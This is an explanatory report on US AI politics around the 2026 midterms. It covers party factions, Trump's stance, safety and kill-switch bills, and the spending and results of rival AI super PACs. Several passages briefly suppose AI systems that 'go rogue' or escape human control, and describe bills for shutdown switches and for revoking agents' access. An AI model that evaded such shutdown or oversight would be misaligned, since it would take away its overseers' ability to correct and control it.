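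According to The American Conservative, the populist right's proposals on jobs are often vague because protecting workers from the market is an uncomfortable subject for Republicans. The Institute for Family Studies, one of the populist right's main policy groups, has been clearer about the politics. *Big Tech goes down with GOP*, by McHugh, Sutton and colleagues, reported that Daniel Cochrane, a senior fellow at the institute, complained after the election that some in the administration had chosen to align themselves with "Big Tech and corporate plutocrats".

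National security conservatives mostly agree with the tech right that America should build AI quickly, but the two groups disagree about exports. Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, support selling advanced chips to Chinese customers, while analysts at the American Enterprise Institute and the Hudson Institute, two conservative research organizations, oppose it. Both sides say they want America to stay ahead of China, so they are arguing about how to do that. The conservatives' opposition to these sales also makes them useful to AI safety groups, which want chip limits for a different reason.

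Most elected Republicans belong to none of these camps. The American Conservative describes them as generally pro-business, not very interested in AI and open to persuasion. They usually side with the tech right but will make minor concessions, such as asking data centers to pay for their own electricity. Sponsors of a federal safety bill would have to find most of their Republican votes among these members, because there are too few committed populists.

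The next presidential primary may force some of them to choose. Vance is a protégé of the technology investor Peter Thiel and gave a strongly accelerationist speech in Paris in 2025, but he is also Catholic, and the pope has condemned the uncontrolled use of AI. NonZero Newsletter argues that Bannon's support for AI safety could hurt Vance's chances of winning the 2028 nomination. DeSantis, who is widely expected to run again, has already distanced himself from Trump's position, according to the Associated Press's *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026).

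### Trump's position in 2026

In late 2025, Trump ordered his administration to challenge state AI laws. The following March, the White House published a framework for Congress. According to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the White House asked Congress to protect children, prevent a surge in electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and educate Americans about AI. Populists could like much of this, but none of it dealt with losing control of AI.

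Later that spring or in the summer, the White House also issued an executive order on testing the most advanced models, a step toward oversight, though a reader replying to Saunders's article called it "watered down". Trump remained enthusiastic in public, saying in one post that data centers produced "LIQUID GOLD" and warning that Democrats would lose the technology to China.

In September Trump called warnings about AI a hoax and, according to Axios, said the only guardrail it needed was a strong, smart president. Associated Press' *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals* (2026) reports that his likely opponents quickly used these remarks to set themselves apart from him.

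Less than two weeks later Trump signed the White House Accord, a voluntary auditing agreement with six technology companies. The text left room for future regulation, but Trump described the approach as "self-policing". Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that the White House created a Super Intelligence Force in October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

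Trump had therefore accepted that somebody should watch the companies, but not that Congress or the states should be able to compel them. This is a smaller reversal than it looks, because a president can change an executive task force whenever he likes and companies can leave a voluntary accord.

Trump may still move further. The American Conservative says his views on AI seem not to be deeply rooted or fixed, and that Sacks's departure as his main AI adviser left something of a vacuum. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) suggests that Trump might blame his advisers for the election defeat and sign a law he would once have rejected, especially if the companies soften their opposition. Hashim made this guess the morning after the election, and there has been little sign of such a shift since. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella,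 2026) reports that Trump had promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Democrats won. In early December the Associated Press still described him as hostile to anything that might hinder the industry.

### What Democrats disagree about

Democrats spent much of 2026 agreeing that Trump was wrong about AI without saying what they would do instead. In August, Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* (2026) reported that the party hadn't stated a vision for AI. That month, Sanders called on AI companies to stop building machines that humans can't control. For *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026), Axios asked nearly 20 possible presidential candidates whether they agreed, and only one answered directly.

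Progressives such as Sanders and Greg Casar want moratoriums on data centers and protection for workers, often paid for with new taxes. They draw support from unions that fear job losses and from environmental groups. But progressives disagree about whether AI is worth having. *At Netroots Nation, Progressives Divided on AI* (Jackson, 2026) describes a debate among organizers in which some wanted a "people's AI" outside Silicon Valley's control and others thought the technology was beyond saving.

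Moderate Democrats often want a weaker version of what progressives want. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that moderates prefer agreements in which a data center's developer promises benefits to the community, and that they would pace advanced AI development rather than ban it. Axios reported that New York Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a one-year pause on data centers, while Kristen Gonzalez, a progressive state senator, had wanted three years.

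Axios' *Democrats' divide over AI frames a debate for 2028* (2025) summarizes the moderates' case as embracing AI to beat China and winning the jobs that data centers bring. The jobs argument can divide the party's supporters, because construction workers may want to build a data center that environmental groups want to stop.

Another group of Democrats has adopted the AI safety movement's demands, especially independent audits of the most powerful models and limits on chip exports. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, have outlined a bill that would create a federal agency to set standards and an emergency switch for the government to shut models down. Jacobs also worked with Casar on a tax plan for displaced workers, so the camps overlap.

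Democrats close to the industry worry that the party has already lost too many voters and donors by attacking technology companies. Dave Vorland of the Chamber of Progress, a center-left group with corporate partners, made this case in a 65-page report that Saunders discusses. He cites the Democratic pollster David Shor, who found that in November 2025 the seven largest technology companies had an average net favorability of +34, while "Big Tech" had −2. Voters may therefore dislike the phrase more than the companies. Vorland also argued that populism about technology would fail at the polls, but Democrats then won in November with plenty of that populism. They had so many other advantages that the election is a poor test of his argument, though the result surely made others harder to persuade.

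Critics say donors explain these Democrats' views. In *Corporate Democrats Are Foolishly Surrendering the AI Fight*, Heer (2025) accused party leaders of letting money shape their position, and Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026) reported that some Democrats feared losing more support in Silicon Valley. In January, 11 advocacy groups protested that Ted Lieu, Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, the leaders of a new House Democratic commission on AI, had deep ties to the industry.

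The later records of those three make the charge less convincing. Leading the Future's Democratic arm endorsed Gottheimer, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*, but he then wrote a bill on monitoring AI agents and revoking their access. Lieu wrote a bill requiring developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems. The AI safety side's super PAC helped Foushee in her primary. Safety-minded Democrats also have wealthy donors. Three-quarters of Bores's donations came from outside New York, many from rich supporters of AI safety, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem*. Donors may simply choose politicians who already agree with them.

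Ro Khanna is even harder to classify. He opposed SB 1047 in 2024. In January 2026 an advocate told Axios that his appointment as the senior Democrat on the House China committee might be a big win for Nvidia. By that autumn he was backing a ban on superintelligence.

### The incoming majority's plans

Before the election, many Democrats feared that Republicans would pass their own bill before the new Congress met, and responded with competing proposals. Maria Cantwell, then in line to lead the Senate Commerce Committee if her party won, called for "constant oversight" of the most advanced models by government and independent experts. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona proposed a public jobs program for people who lose their jobs to AI. Lori Trahan, already a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, published a separate bill on companies' liability.

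Hashim and Irwin report that Democratic leaders were annoyed that Trahan had bypassed them on the FRONTIER Act, and that many members rejected the bill because it would preempt state laws. Cantwell's framework didn't discuss preemption.

In one respect, winning made it harder for Democrats to agree, because the new members had run on very different platforms. Irwin and colleagues found that some Democrats wanted to begin with easy measures, such as turning existing state disclosure rules into federal law, while many newcomers had no settled view. One party insider told them, "There is no plan. It's just various tribes warring in the dark." Rogé Karma of The Atlantic, quoted by the conservative site Hot Air, argued that Democrats didn't even agree on which problems to solve.

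By December 4, Democrats shared a list of proposals. The Associated Press names federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reporting and transparency rules as the leading ones, and some lawmakers also proposed a kill switch. But Democrats still hadn't settled their position on preemption or decided whether to create a Senate committee for AI. They may find investigations easier, since these need no Republican votes or presidential signature. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Senator Ed Markey joked about planting new forests to replace the paper for his party's subpoenas.

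### Who is worried about catastrophe?

A politician can support every item on that list without believing that AI might kill everyone. The table gives a rough judgment of how much catastrophic risk matters to each faction's case.

| Faction | Role of catastrophic risk | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tech right | No part, for most | Andreessen calls the fear a category error; Musk is an exception |
| Populist right | One reason among several for some, no part for others | Bannon signed an appeal to pause superintelligence; most of the group talks about jobs, families and power |
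| National security conservatives | No part, for most | They want chip limits because of China |
| Business-minded Republicans | No part, for most | A few have sponsored shutdown bills |
| Progressive Democrats and AI populists | One reason among several | Sanders lists extinction beside jobs, privacy, children and democracy |
| Moderate Democrats | One reason among several, for a growing number | Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona compares AI with nuclear weapons |
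| Democrats aligned with AI safety groups | The main reason | They want audits and emergency powers for the most advanced models |
| Democrats close to the industry | No part, for most | They stress growth and China, though Gottheimer has a bill on rogue agents |
| AI ethics | No part | Its case rests on harms that AI already causes |
| Pragmatists | Depends on the bill | They work on legislative text rather than a single cause |

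Individuals don't always follow their factions. The American Conservative calls Dean Ball, a former Trump official now at OpenAI, probably the most eloquent of the Republican techno-optimists. But in October Ball wrote that the most pressing question was whether anyone could align a smarter-than-human system with any set of values. He shares the safety movement's technical worry, though his camp mostly rejects the laws the movement supports.

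The biggest change came among Democratic senators. In late November, Axios reported that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly feared their most powerful models couldn't be released safely. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) reports that Kelly responded by demanding safeguards and independent examiners inside the companies, and that Brian Schatz of Hawaii called waiting until the next year indefensible. On December 2, Sanders declared AI a national emergency. His speech followed Dario Amodei's announcement that Anthropic was halting development of its most advanced models, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026).

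Three months earlier, most of the party's possible presidential candidates had avoided the subject. If Democratic leaders keep talking about loss of control while Trump dismisses it, they will give voters the kind of party cue that Carmines and Stimson describe. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia even warned of human extinction in his victory speech.

### Do these divisions change votes?

Divisions among Republicans have affected which bills survive more than how members vote. Blackburn's change of mind had doomed the ban on state AI laws before the Senate voted 99 to 1 against it, and Utah's safety bill died after the White House objected. No Republican critic of the industry has yet helped pass a federal AI safety law against Trump's wishes.

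Some Republicans have gone beyond rhetoric. Nathaniel Moran of Texas joined Lieu's shutdown bill, and Mike Lawler of New York joined Gottheimer's. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, introduced a bill requiring a way for humans to shut AI systems down, but the Senate blocked it in September. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue". Governor Greg Abbott of Texas courted data centers, later paused their permits, and then lost to a Democrat who wanted a moratorium. The tech right disliked these positions, but none of these Republicans had to defy Trump on a vote that decided whether a bill became law.

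Divisions among Democrats have already changed the law in states the party governs. Newsom vetoed a safety bill that most of his state's Democratic legislators supported, and Hochul chose a shorter pause than Gonzalez wanted. These divisions mattered less in Congress while Republicans controlled the agenda, but they will matter much more from January, particularly in the Senate.

House Democrats hold 259 seats, so they can lose 41 members' votes and still reach the 218 needed when everyone votes. But in the Senate, Democrats already need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster, and they would need seven if three Democrats didn't support the bill.

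A bill could lose votes whether its preemption of state law is strong or weak. Adam Thierer, a libertarian policy analyst, said there would be no compromise unless Cantwell got serious about overriding state rules for the most advanced models. Many Democrats consider such an override unacceptable. Hashim expects narrower preemption and tougher safety standards to pass early in 2027, but preemption weak enough for progressives may attract too few Republicans. If Trump opposed a bill whose outcome depended on Republican senators, the vote would show whether the populist right will vote against him or only criticize his friends.

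## What did the rival AI super PACs achieve in the 2026 elections?

The AI super PACs won most of the races they entered, largely because they chose candidates who were likely to win anyway. In the closer November races, party predicted the winner better than AI policy did.

### Who paid for the super PACs?

Leading the Future supports candidates of either party who want one national set of AI rules instead of separate state laws. It copied its structure from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC, and the two share a strategist, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. Fairshake spent nearly $200 million in 2024 and helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat skeptical of cryptocurrency.

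Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded Andreessen Horowitz, each gave Leading the Future $25 million, according to Transformer's *Leading the Future* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million, which OpenAI calls a personal donation. The couple backed out of a pledge to give $25 million more, according to a New York Times report cited in Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). They did so after criticism from OpenAI employees who wanted stricter regulation, according to MarketWatch reporting cited in newmoney's *Γιατί το super PAC της AI δεν καταφέρνει να επηρεάσει την πολιτική* (2026). The industry's disagreement was therefore within OpenAI as well as between OpenAI's backers and Anthropic.

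Leading the Future passes its money to Think Big, which spends on Democratic candidates, and American Mission, which spends on Republican ones. In October 2026 a third committee, Building the Future, began advertising for candidates who favor data centers. The network's ads often don't mention AI, so a voter who liked one may not have known that it concerned AI. The Los Angeles Times article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) describes a strategy of talking about whatever voters already care about, such as immigration or economic opportunity.

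Public First was founded to counter Leading the Future. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, runs it with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. Stewart said at its launch, "This isn't a partisan issue", according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026). The group wants stronger oversight of AI companies and opposes overriding state laws without adequate federal safeguards. It has a Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy, and a Republican arm, Defending Our Values.

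Public First Action, the nonprofit behind these committees, had raised $80 million by the end of June. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February and at least $40 million by October. At the end of June, however, a person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had given nothing beyond the first $20 million (*AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Either Anthropic gave the rest later or the source was wrong.

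The nonprofit campaigns for transparency but doesn't have to name its own donors. Anthropic had barred it from using the first $20 million to influence federal elections, so Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* concluded that at least $5.5 million had reached the super PACs from other, anonymous donors. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists $3.15 million given openly by six people at Anthropic, including $1 million from Dario Amodei and $400,000 from Jan Leike, the former OpenAI safety researcher.

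Leading the Future also faces questions about disclosure. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reports on a Campaign Legal Center complaint to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). The complaint alleges that Think Big and American Mission each sent more than 90 percent of their spending to two Delaware corporations, hiding which firms made the ads. The commission may not agree with the allegation.

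The other two committees are populist. Guardrails Alliance, which started in June, gets money from teachers' and professors' unions and from people who work in the AI industry. Tomorrow Together raises money from Democratic donors, and one of its leaders, Rob Flaherty, worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign. Gage describes their shared aim as making AI money toxic and making Democrats the party that stands up to the industry. Unlike the two larger networks, these committees spend more on opposing candidates than on supporting them.

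### How much did each side spend, and on which party?

By November 6, Gage had counted $27.9 million in independent expenditures from the industry side and $44.4 million from Public First, the populist committees and their allies. Independent expenditures are what a committee spends on ads, mailings and messages for or against a candidate.

In late November, Citation Needed put Leading the Future's spending much higher, at $37.3 million. Committees have to report spending quickly just before an election, so late filings probably don't explain the whole difference. Gage's figure may leave out spending against candidates. Citation Needed counted $29.1 million spent supporting candidates and $8.2 million spent opposing Alex Bores. If the $37.3 million total is right and the $44.4 million counted for the side that favored regulation is complete, that side outspent the industry by about a fifth,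 rather than by three-fifths.

On December 1, Transformer's *Think Big* (2026) listed a total of $18.79 million for that committee, and Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) listed $18.49 million for its rival. The committees' first post-election reports were due on December 3, so the totals may still change.

Announced totals are much less reliable. Leading the Future said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). But the lead committee had reported only $75.98 million to the FEC by October 14, according to Libnanews' *Demokratisches Primat von 2028* (2026). It had transferred $47 million of that to other committees, so adding those transfers to the other committees' spending counts the same money twice.

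The table uses Citation Needed's figures, in millions of dollars, to show where each network's money went.

| Network | For Democrats | Against Democrats | For Republicans | Against Republicans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, late November | 10.3 | 8.2 | 18.8 | 0 | 37.3 |
| Public First, late October | 15.6 | 0 | 6.5 | 0.8 | 23.3 |

Public First's row adds up to slightly less than its total because the count doesn't assign every dollar.

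Both networks supported candidates from both parties, as the industry description predicts. Each spent more on one party than the other, but Public First's Democratic lean comes from a single candidate, Bores, who accounts for $13.2 million of its spending on Democrats in this count. Without him, Public First spent about $2.4 million supporting Democrats and $6.5 million supporting Republicans, which it would be unlikely to do if it considered AI safety a Democratic cause.

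The two networks even helped the same Republican, Kevin Hern, a Senate candidate in Oklahoma. Transformer's *OK Senate* lists $808,341 for him from Defending Our Values and $473,518 from American Mission. The networks can't both have expected him to vote their way on every AI bill. One or both may have wanted a friendly relationship with a likely senator.

The populist committees were more partisan in their spending. According to a Newsweek analysis of filings through the third quarter, cited by Financial Express (2026), groups skeptical of AI had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats.

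Leading the Future's donors were also more partisan than their super PAC. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million in the election, mainly to Republicans. Even so, the White House was unhappy that Leading the Future supported some Democrats. A former White House deputy chief of staff announced a rival group, Innovation Council Action, with a claimed $100 million to promote Trump's AI agenda. Nearly three months later, Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* found no record of the group spending anything on elections.

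### Alex Bores and the primaries

No race attracted more AI money than the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, where Bores was running to succeed the retiring Jerry Nadler. The district, in central Manhattan, is so Democratic that the primary would probably decide the seat. Think Big spent $8.16 million against Bores. In an early ad, it argued that laws like his RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*.

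Jobs and Democracy spent $15.03 million supporting Bores, 81 percent of its 2026 spending on candidates. You Can Push Back, a super PAC started by the cryptocurrency investor Chris Larsen, had added nearly $2 million by the eve of the primary. Bores lost to Micah Lasher on June 23.

Bores blamed AI "oligarchs" for his defeat, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Miller and colleagues similarly say the technology industry's money buried him. This is hard to accept as the full explanation, because his supporters outspent Think Big by about two to one. Just before the vote, Michigan Public thought the ads had mainly made Bores better known in a crowded field. If neither side had spent anything, he might have done better or lost by more. His defeat also doesn't show that Manhattan Democrats opposed AI regulation, because Think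 Big's attacks on Bores don't mean Lasher opposed it.

Leading the Future may have been trying to intimidate other politicians. Molly White told Michigan Public that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, but that the winning side could use the result to threaten other candidates. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, made the same accusation after the election, in comments reported in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. Election results won't show whether legislators drop safety bills because of what happened to Bores. At least one candidate, Manny Rutinel, wasn't deterred. He had promoted AI laws in Colorado's legislature, made them central to his House campaign, and won a swing seat.

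Both networks did well in other primaries. When Rep. Lieu's office posted an account of the spending, Leading the Future had supported 28 candidates. Of these, 25 had won, two hadn't yet faced voters, and one, Jesse Jackson Jr. of Illinois, had lost. Public First had been active in 11 races and had lost only Bores's.

These records are weak evidence that the money changed results. In Texas, for example, American Mission spent $747,550 on Chris Gober and $511,025 on a candidate named Steinmann. Both won more than half the vote and avoided a runoff, so Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* concludes that their races were never close. A committee can win almost every time by supporting favorites, though those candidates may still be grateful for the support.

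### A Democrat in North Carolina and a Republican in Florida

Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina beat Nida Allam, a progressive challenger, in a Democratic primary in March. Jobs and Democracy, whose network wanted stricter AI rules, spent $1.62 million supporting Foushee, even though advocacy groups had accused her of being too close to the industry.

The populist description is incomplete, because critics of the industry did not unite against Foushee, the incumbent whom these groups distrusted. The safety side and the party's left wing backed different candidates. Public First may have considered Foushee better on AI or just more likely to win, and we can't tell which from the primary. The primary does show that money from an AI company can go to either side of a dispute among Democrats, even when that company favors regulation.

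In Florida's 25th district, the networks supported opposite parties. Leading the Future spent more than $300,000 during the primaries to support the Democratic incumbent, Jared Moskowitz. Public First's Defending Our Values spent about $1.6 million to influence the Republican primary. It spent $857,426 supporting Scott Singer, according to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC*, and about $740,000 opposing Daniel Franzese. Moskowitz won in November.

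Moskowitz, the Democratic incumbent, had money from the AI industry and beat Singer, the Republican supported by the group calling for stricter rules. If voters had wanted to punish candidates backed by AI industry money, Singer should have gained. But this is only one race, incumbents usually have advantages, and Democrats won nearly everywhere that year. Most voters also had no reason to know who had paid for ads in an earlier primary. Still, it is one of the few November races where voting against the industry's choice meant voting for a Republican.

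### What happened in November?

Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats and won offices that had seemed out of reach, including the governorship of Texas, where Gina Hinojosa defeated Greg Abbott. Miller and colleagues report that by then both large AI networks had mostly stopped directly supporting candidates, except in races that looked safe.

Leading the Future's caution has two plausible explanations. Critics told MarketWatch that AI had become so unpopular that candidates no longer wanted the group's help, and one of them contrasted this with cryptocurrency, which most people rarely encounter. The group could also have been saving its money. It finished the election with more than $20 million unspent and says it is preparing for 2028.

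The network entered three competitive races and lost all of them. American Mission spent more than $500,000 each on Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana. The network spent the most that autumn on Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, who had taken over her late brother Lindsey's seat in July and received $5.2 million in support from American Mission and Building the Future. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and set up a website with that name.

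Graham received 46.5 percent of the vote in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Carson told Politico that Graham's defeat showed that "being pro-data center can't help you." Her support for data centers didn't prevent her defeat, but she had also been in office for only a few months and was running in a very bad year for Republicans. All three of Leading the Future's losing candidates were Republicans, and the Democrat it had supported in Florida won.

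### Party or AI policy?

Public First's candidates are a better comparison, because the same network chose Democrats and Republicans partly for their views on AI. Gage's guide lists nine of these candidates.

| | Won in November | Lost in November |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter, Bob Brooks, Scott Wiener | None |
| Republicans | Pete Ricketts | Carlos De La Cruz, Rhett Marques, Scott Singer, Alex Mealer |

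All nine candidates were acceptable to the AI safety side, so a rule that acceptable candidates win would predict nine victories. It would be right five times, about as often as a coin flip. A rule that Democrats win and Republicans lose would be right eight times, and wrong only about Ricketts.

If party had nothing to do with winning, all four Democrats would still have won by chance about 4 percent of the time. There are 126 ways to choose five winners from nine candidates, and only five of those include all four Democrats.

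The list is incomplete, however. Transformer's records show that Defending Our Values also supported Kevin Hern, Celeste Maloy of Utah and John Cowan. If all three won, Republicans would have four victories and four defeats, and the chance of such a lopsided result would rise to about 14 percent. The candidates also weren't a random sample, because some ran in much harder districts than others. The list can't support the claim that voters rewarded candidates for favoring AI safety. If they did, the effect was too small for most of the Republicans on the list to win.

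AI policy may still have had an effect. A candidate's position on AI might shift the vote by two points, say, which would matter in a close race but wouldn't be visible in a list of wins and losses when the whole country is moving toward one party.

The same test weakens the populists' most impressive statistic. Gage reports that Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance went "11 for 11" because every candidate they targeted lost. Tomorrow Together targeted six Republicans: Jon Husted, Roger Marshall, Juan Ciscomani, Tom Barrett, Derrick Van Orden and Rob Bresnahan. Guardrails Alliance targeted five candidates: Husted, Flint, Buckhout, Jay Feely and Jimmy Gomez. Husted is on both lists, so the two groups targeted only ten candidates, nine of them Republicans.

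Predicting that Republicans would lose gets nine of the ten right without any reference to AI. A clean sweep is also less surprising if the committees picked vulnerable opponents. If each of the nine Republicans independently had a 90 percent chance of losing, all nine would lose about 39 percent of the time (0.9⁹). The true probability is probably higher, because a national swing moves every race in the same direction. Gage herself warns that the effects of the money and the wave are hard to separate.

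Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, is the exception. Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million against him and he lost, even though his party did well almost everywhere. The swing against Republicans can't explain his defeat. The AI money may have contributed, but incumbents can lose for many local reasons, and we can't tell from a single defeat which mattered.

Conservative spending did no better when its connection to AI was unclear. Alliance for a Better Future spent about $1 million on Mike Rogers in Michigan, $810,000 on Susan Collins in Maine and $171,000 on Ashley Hinson in Iowa. All three Republican Senate candidates lost.

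### The data center measures

Voters went against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, according to Gage, who cites a count by Route Fifty. Almost 20 of the measures were in Ohio. The industry's only victory was in Harwood, North Dakota. Tallies can differ because local measures take many forms and people have to decide which to count. With four more defeats, making it 44 of 45, the industry would still have won about 2 percent of the measures.

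These results are the best evidence for a revolt that crosses party lines, because ballot measures don't have party labels. A Republican could vote for every Republican candidate and still try to keep a data center out of town, and CBS News' exit poll suggests that many did.

But the results probably overstate national opposition to data centers, because people organize these votes where someone has proposed one and the neighbors are already angry. People can also oppose a data center without fearing a loss of control over AI.

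### A vote against AI or a vote against Trump?

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits opposition to data centers with helping to shape key races. Shaunna Thomas, who founded Guardrails Alliance and had campaigned on the issue, said standing with the technology industry was an "absolute catastrophe" for Republicans. The Republican lobbyist Greta Joynes agreed that her party's message on AI had failed, and said the promise to beat China "did not resonate at all" where Republicans needed it.

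The other reading is that voters were angry with Trump and would have elected Democrats whatever the candidates said about AI. The Blaze (2026) reports that almost 40 percent of voters in exit polls named the economy as their top concern and nearly a third named the state of democracy. It also cites Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress, who found that Democratic candidates for governor who supported data center bans did worse than those who didn't. His comparison is flawed because states like Michigan and Georgia are harder for a Democrat to win than Massachusetts, regardless of the candidate's position on data centers.

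The defeats of two Republicans who had moved away from the industry give the second reading some support. Husted had welcomed data centers as Ohio's lieutenant governor but later sponsored a bill to protect households from paying for the centers' grid upgrades, and Abbott paused permits in Texas. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a former Republican consultant, told McHugh and colleagues that such changes "might have been too little, too late." He may be right, but the anti-Trump explanation also predicts these defeats.

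The two readings also overlap. Voters who thought Trump served billionaires may have disliked him partly because of his alliance with AI companies. Evan Swarztrauber, a Republican technology consultant, said the war with Iran and its effects at home were the top factors for voters, but his party's association with "runaway AI" certainly wasn't helping. This seems the most reasonable summary of the evidence so far, though it leaves open whether AI moved the national vote by a tenth of a point or by two points.

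Researchers could narrow that range by comparing how counties' votes changed between elections. Suppose Democrats gained 12 points in counties with a disputed data center and 10 points in otherwise similar counties without one. The national mood would account for roughly 10 points, and the dispute for about two. The comparison would work only if both groups had been moving in the same direction beforehand. Researchers would also have to check that Democrats hadn't spent more in the counties with data centers.

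Precinct results from the local measures could show how far opposition to data centers crossed party lines. If 70 percent of voters in a town opposed a data center and 45 percent voted for the Democrat for Congress, then at least 25 percent of voters opposed the data center without voting Democratic. The results wouldn't show whether anyone changed their vote for Congress because of the data center. To find that out, researchers would need to interview the same voters before and after a local dispute began.

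Another approach is to compare Republicans' margins instead of their wins and losses. If margins fell less for Republicans who opposed data centers than for similar Republicans who supported them, their position probably helped, even if most candidates in both groups lost. The same comparison would work for Democrats and for candidates in primaries.

The super PACs themselves could produce the best evidence of whether their ads change votes. A committee could randomly choose which of several similar towns receive its ads about AI, then compare how the towns vote. Since the towns would otherwise differ only by chance, a consistent difference in votes would come from the ads. Leading the Future could easily afford this with the money it has left, and Public First would learn just as much. But neither has an obvious reason to publish a result showing that its ads don't work.

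## How does each description change who joins a coalition?

If AI safety becomes a Democratic cause, advocates can expect committed allies among Democrats and suspicion among Republicans. Presenting it as a fight between the public and the industry attracts more people, but many of them want something other than protection from catastrophe. Presenting it as a conflict within Silicon Valley is probably the worst for recruiting, because advocates who seem to take sides between companies look as if they are working for one of them.

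### A Democratic cause

Party competition can make politicians act quickly on a warning they might otherwise ignore. Jacob Coxon, who had spent years training models at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, about four months after joining. He said the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade." The Big Picture's *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (2026) reports that at least 22 elected leaders, mostly Democrats, called for legislation within 24 hours. Several were possible presidential candidates with an interest in opposing Trump.

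Describing AI safety as a partisan issue can also make politicians reject a compromise. After Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published their draft bill in June, Hashim reported in *The best AI bill yet may not get far* that House Democrats had signaled strong opposition because they didn't want to give Republicans a victory before the midterms. He warned that waiting for a better bill from a Democratic Congress could waste valuable time. Party rivalry was only one obstacle, since many Democrats also objected to preemption and Republican leaders were reportedly skeptical.

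Republicans who join a cause that looks Democratic have to defend their loyalty before they can argue about AI. Power the Future's *Manufactured Outrage* (2026) blames opposition to data centers on environmental groups that want to elect Democrats, and accuses them of "hijacking MAGA". Berrien's *Fake MAGA?*, published in the conservative Daily Wire, accuses Humans First, the conservative group with Tea Party roots, of using a leftist network to set up its protests. A Republican who believes these charges needn't consider whether the protesters are right about AI.

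Republican and Democratic members of Congress are already far apart on data centers. Newsweek scored members' positions, with higher scores for more support. Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97, according to Financial Express' *Why Pro-AI groups poured $29 Million into US midterms* (2026).

But losing an election can change what a party wants. In October, the Republican consultant Evan Swarztrauber predicted in Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026) that Republicans could claim a narrow defeat vindicated light regulation, but might move toward tougher bills if they lost the Senate. They lost the Senate, and Josh Hawley then became the highest-ranking Republican to support a nationwide moratorium on data centers, according to Politico reporting cited in The Week's *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (2026). Hawley was already one of the industry's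 main critics, so his decision is weak evidence that other Republicans will follow.

### A feud between companies

A politician of either party can take a side in a dispute among technologists without breaking with party leaders. Amodei, Altman and Musk have all called for AI development to slow down, so a Republican who distrusts Anthropic can cite Musk, and Democrats who dislike him can cite Amodei.

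Advocates run into trouble when they need help from people who trust none of these men. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* describes both of the large super PAC networks as "unabashed promoters of AI largely backed by tech money." A union organizer who agrees may decide that neither network deserves help.

Effective altruists have a similar problem with both sides. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites a former Biden official who told Politico that Silicon Valley places them one step to the right of Elizabeth Warren, while the left in Washington thinks they "are the devil." Daniel Filan, a researcher at the AI testing organization METR, said "you might think that something was going wrong" if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, a comparison that may explain the suspicion.

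### Should advocates accept Anthropic's help?

Some critics of corporate money still want Public First to receive it. Colin McGlynn, the AI policy adviser at the progressive group Demand Progress Action, told The New Republic that he would rather no AI super PACs existed. Since the Supreme Court allows them, he preferred that some of the money support regulation.

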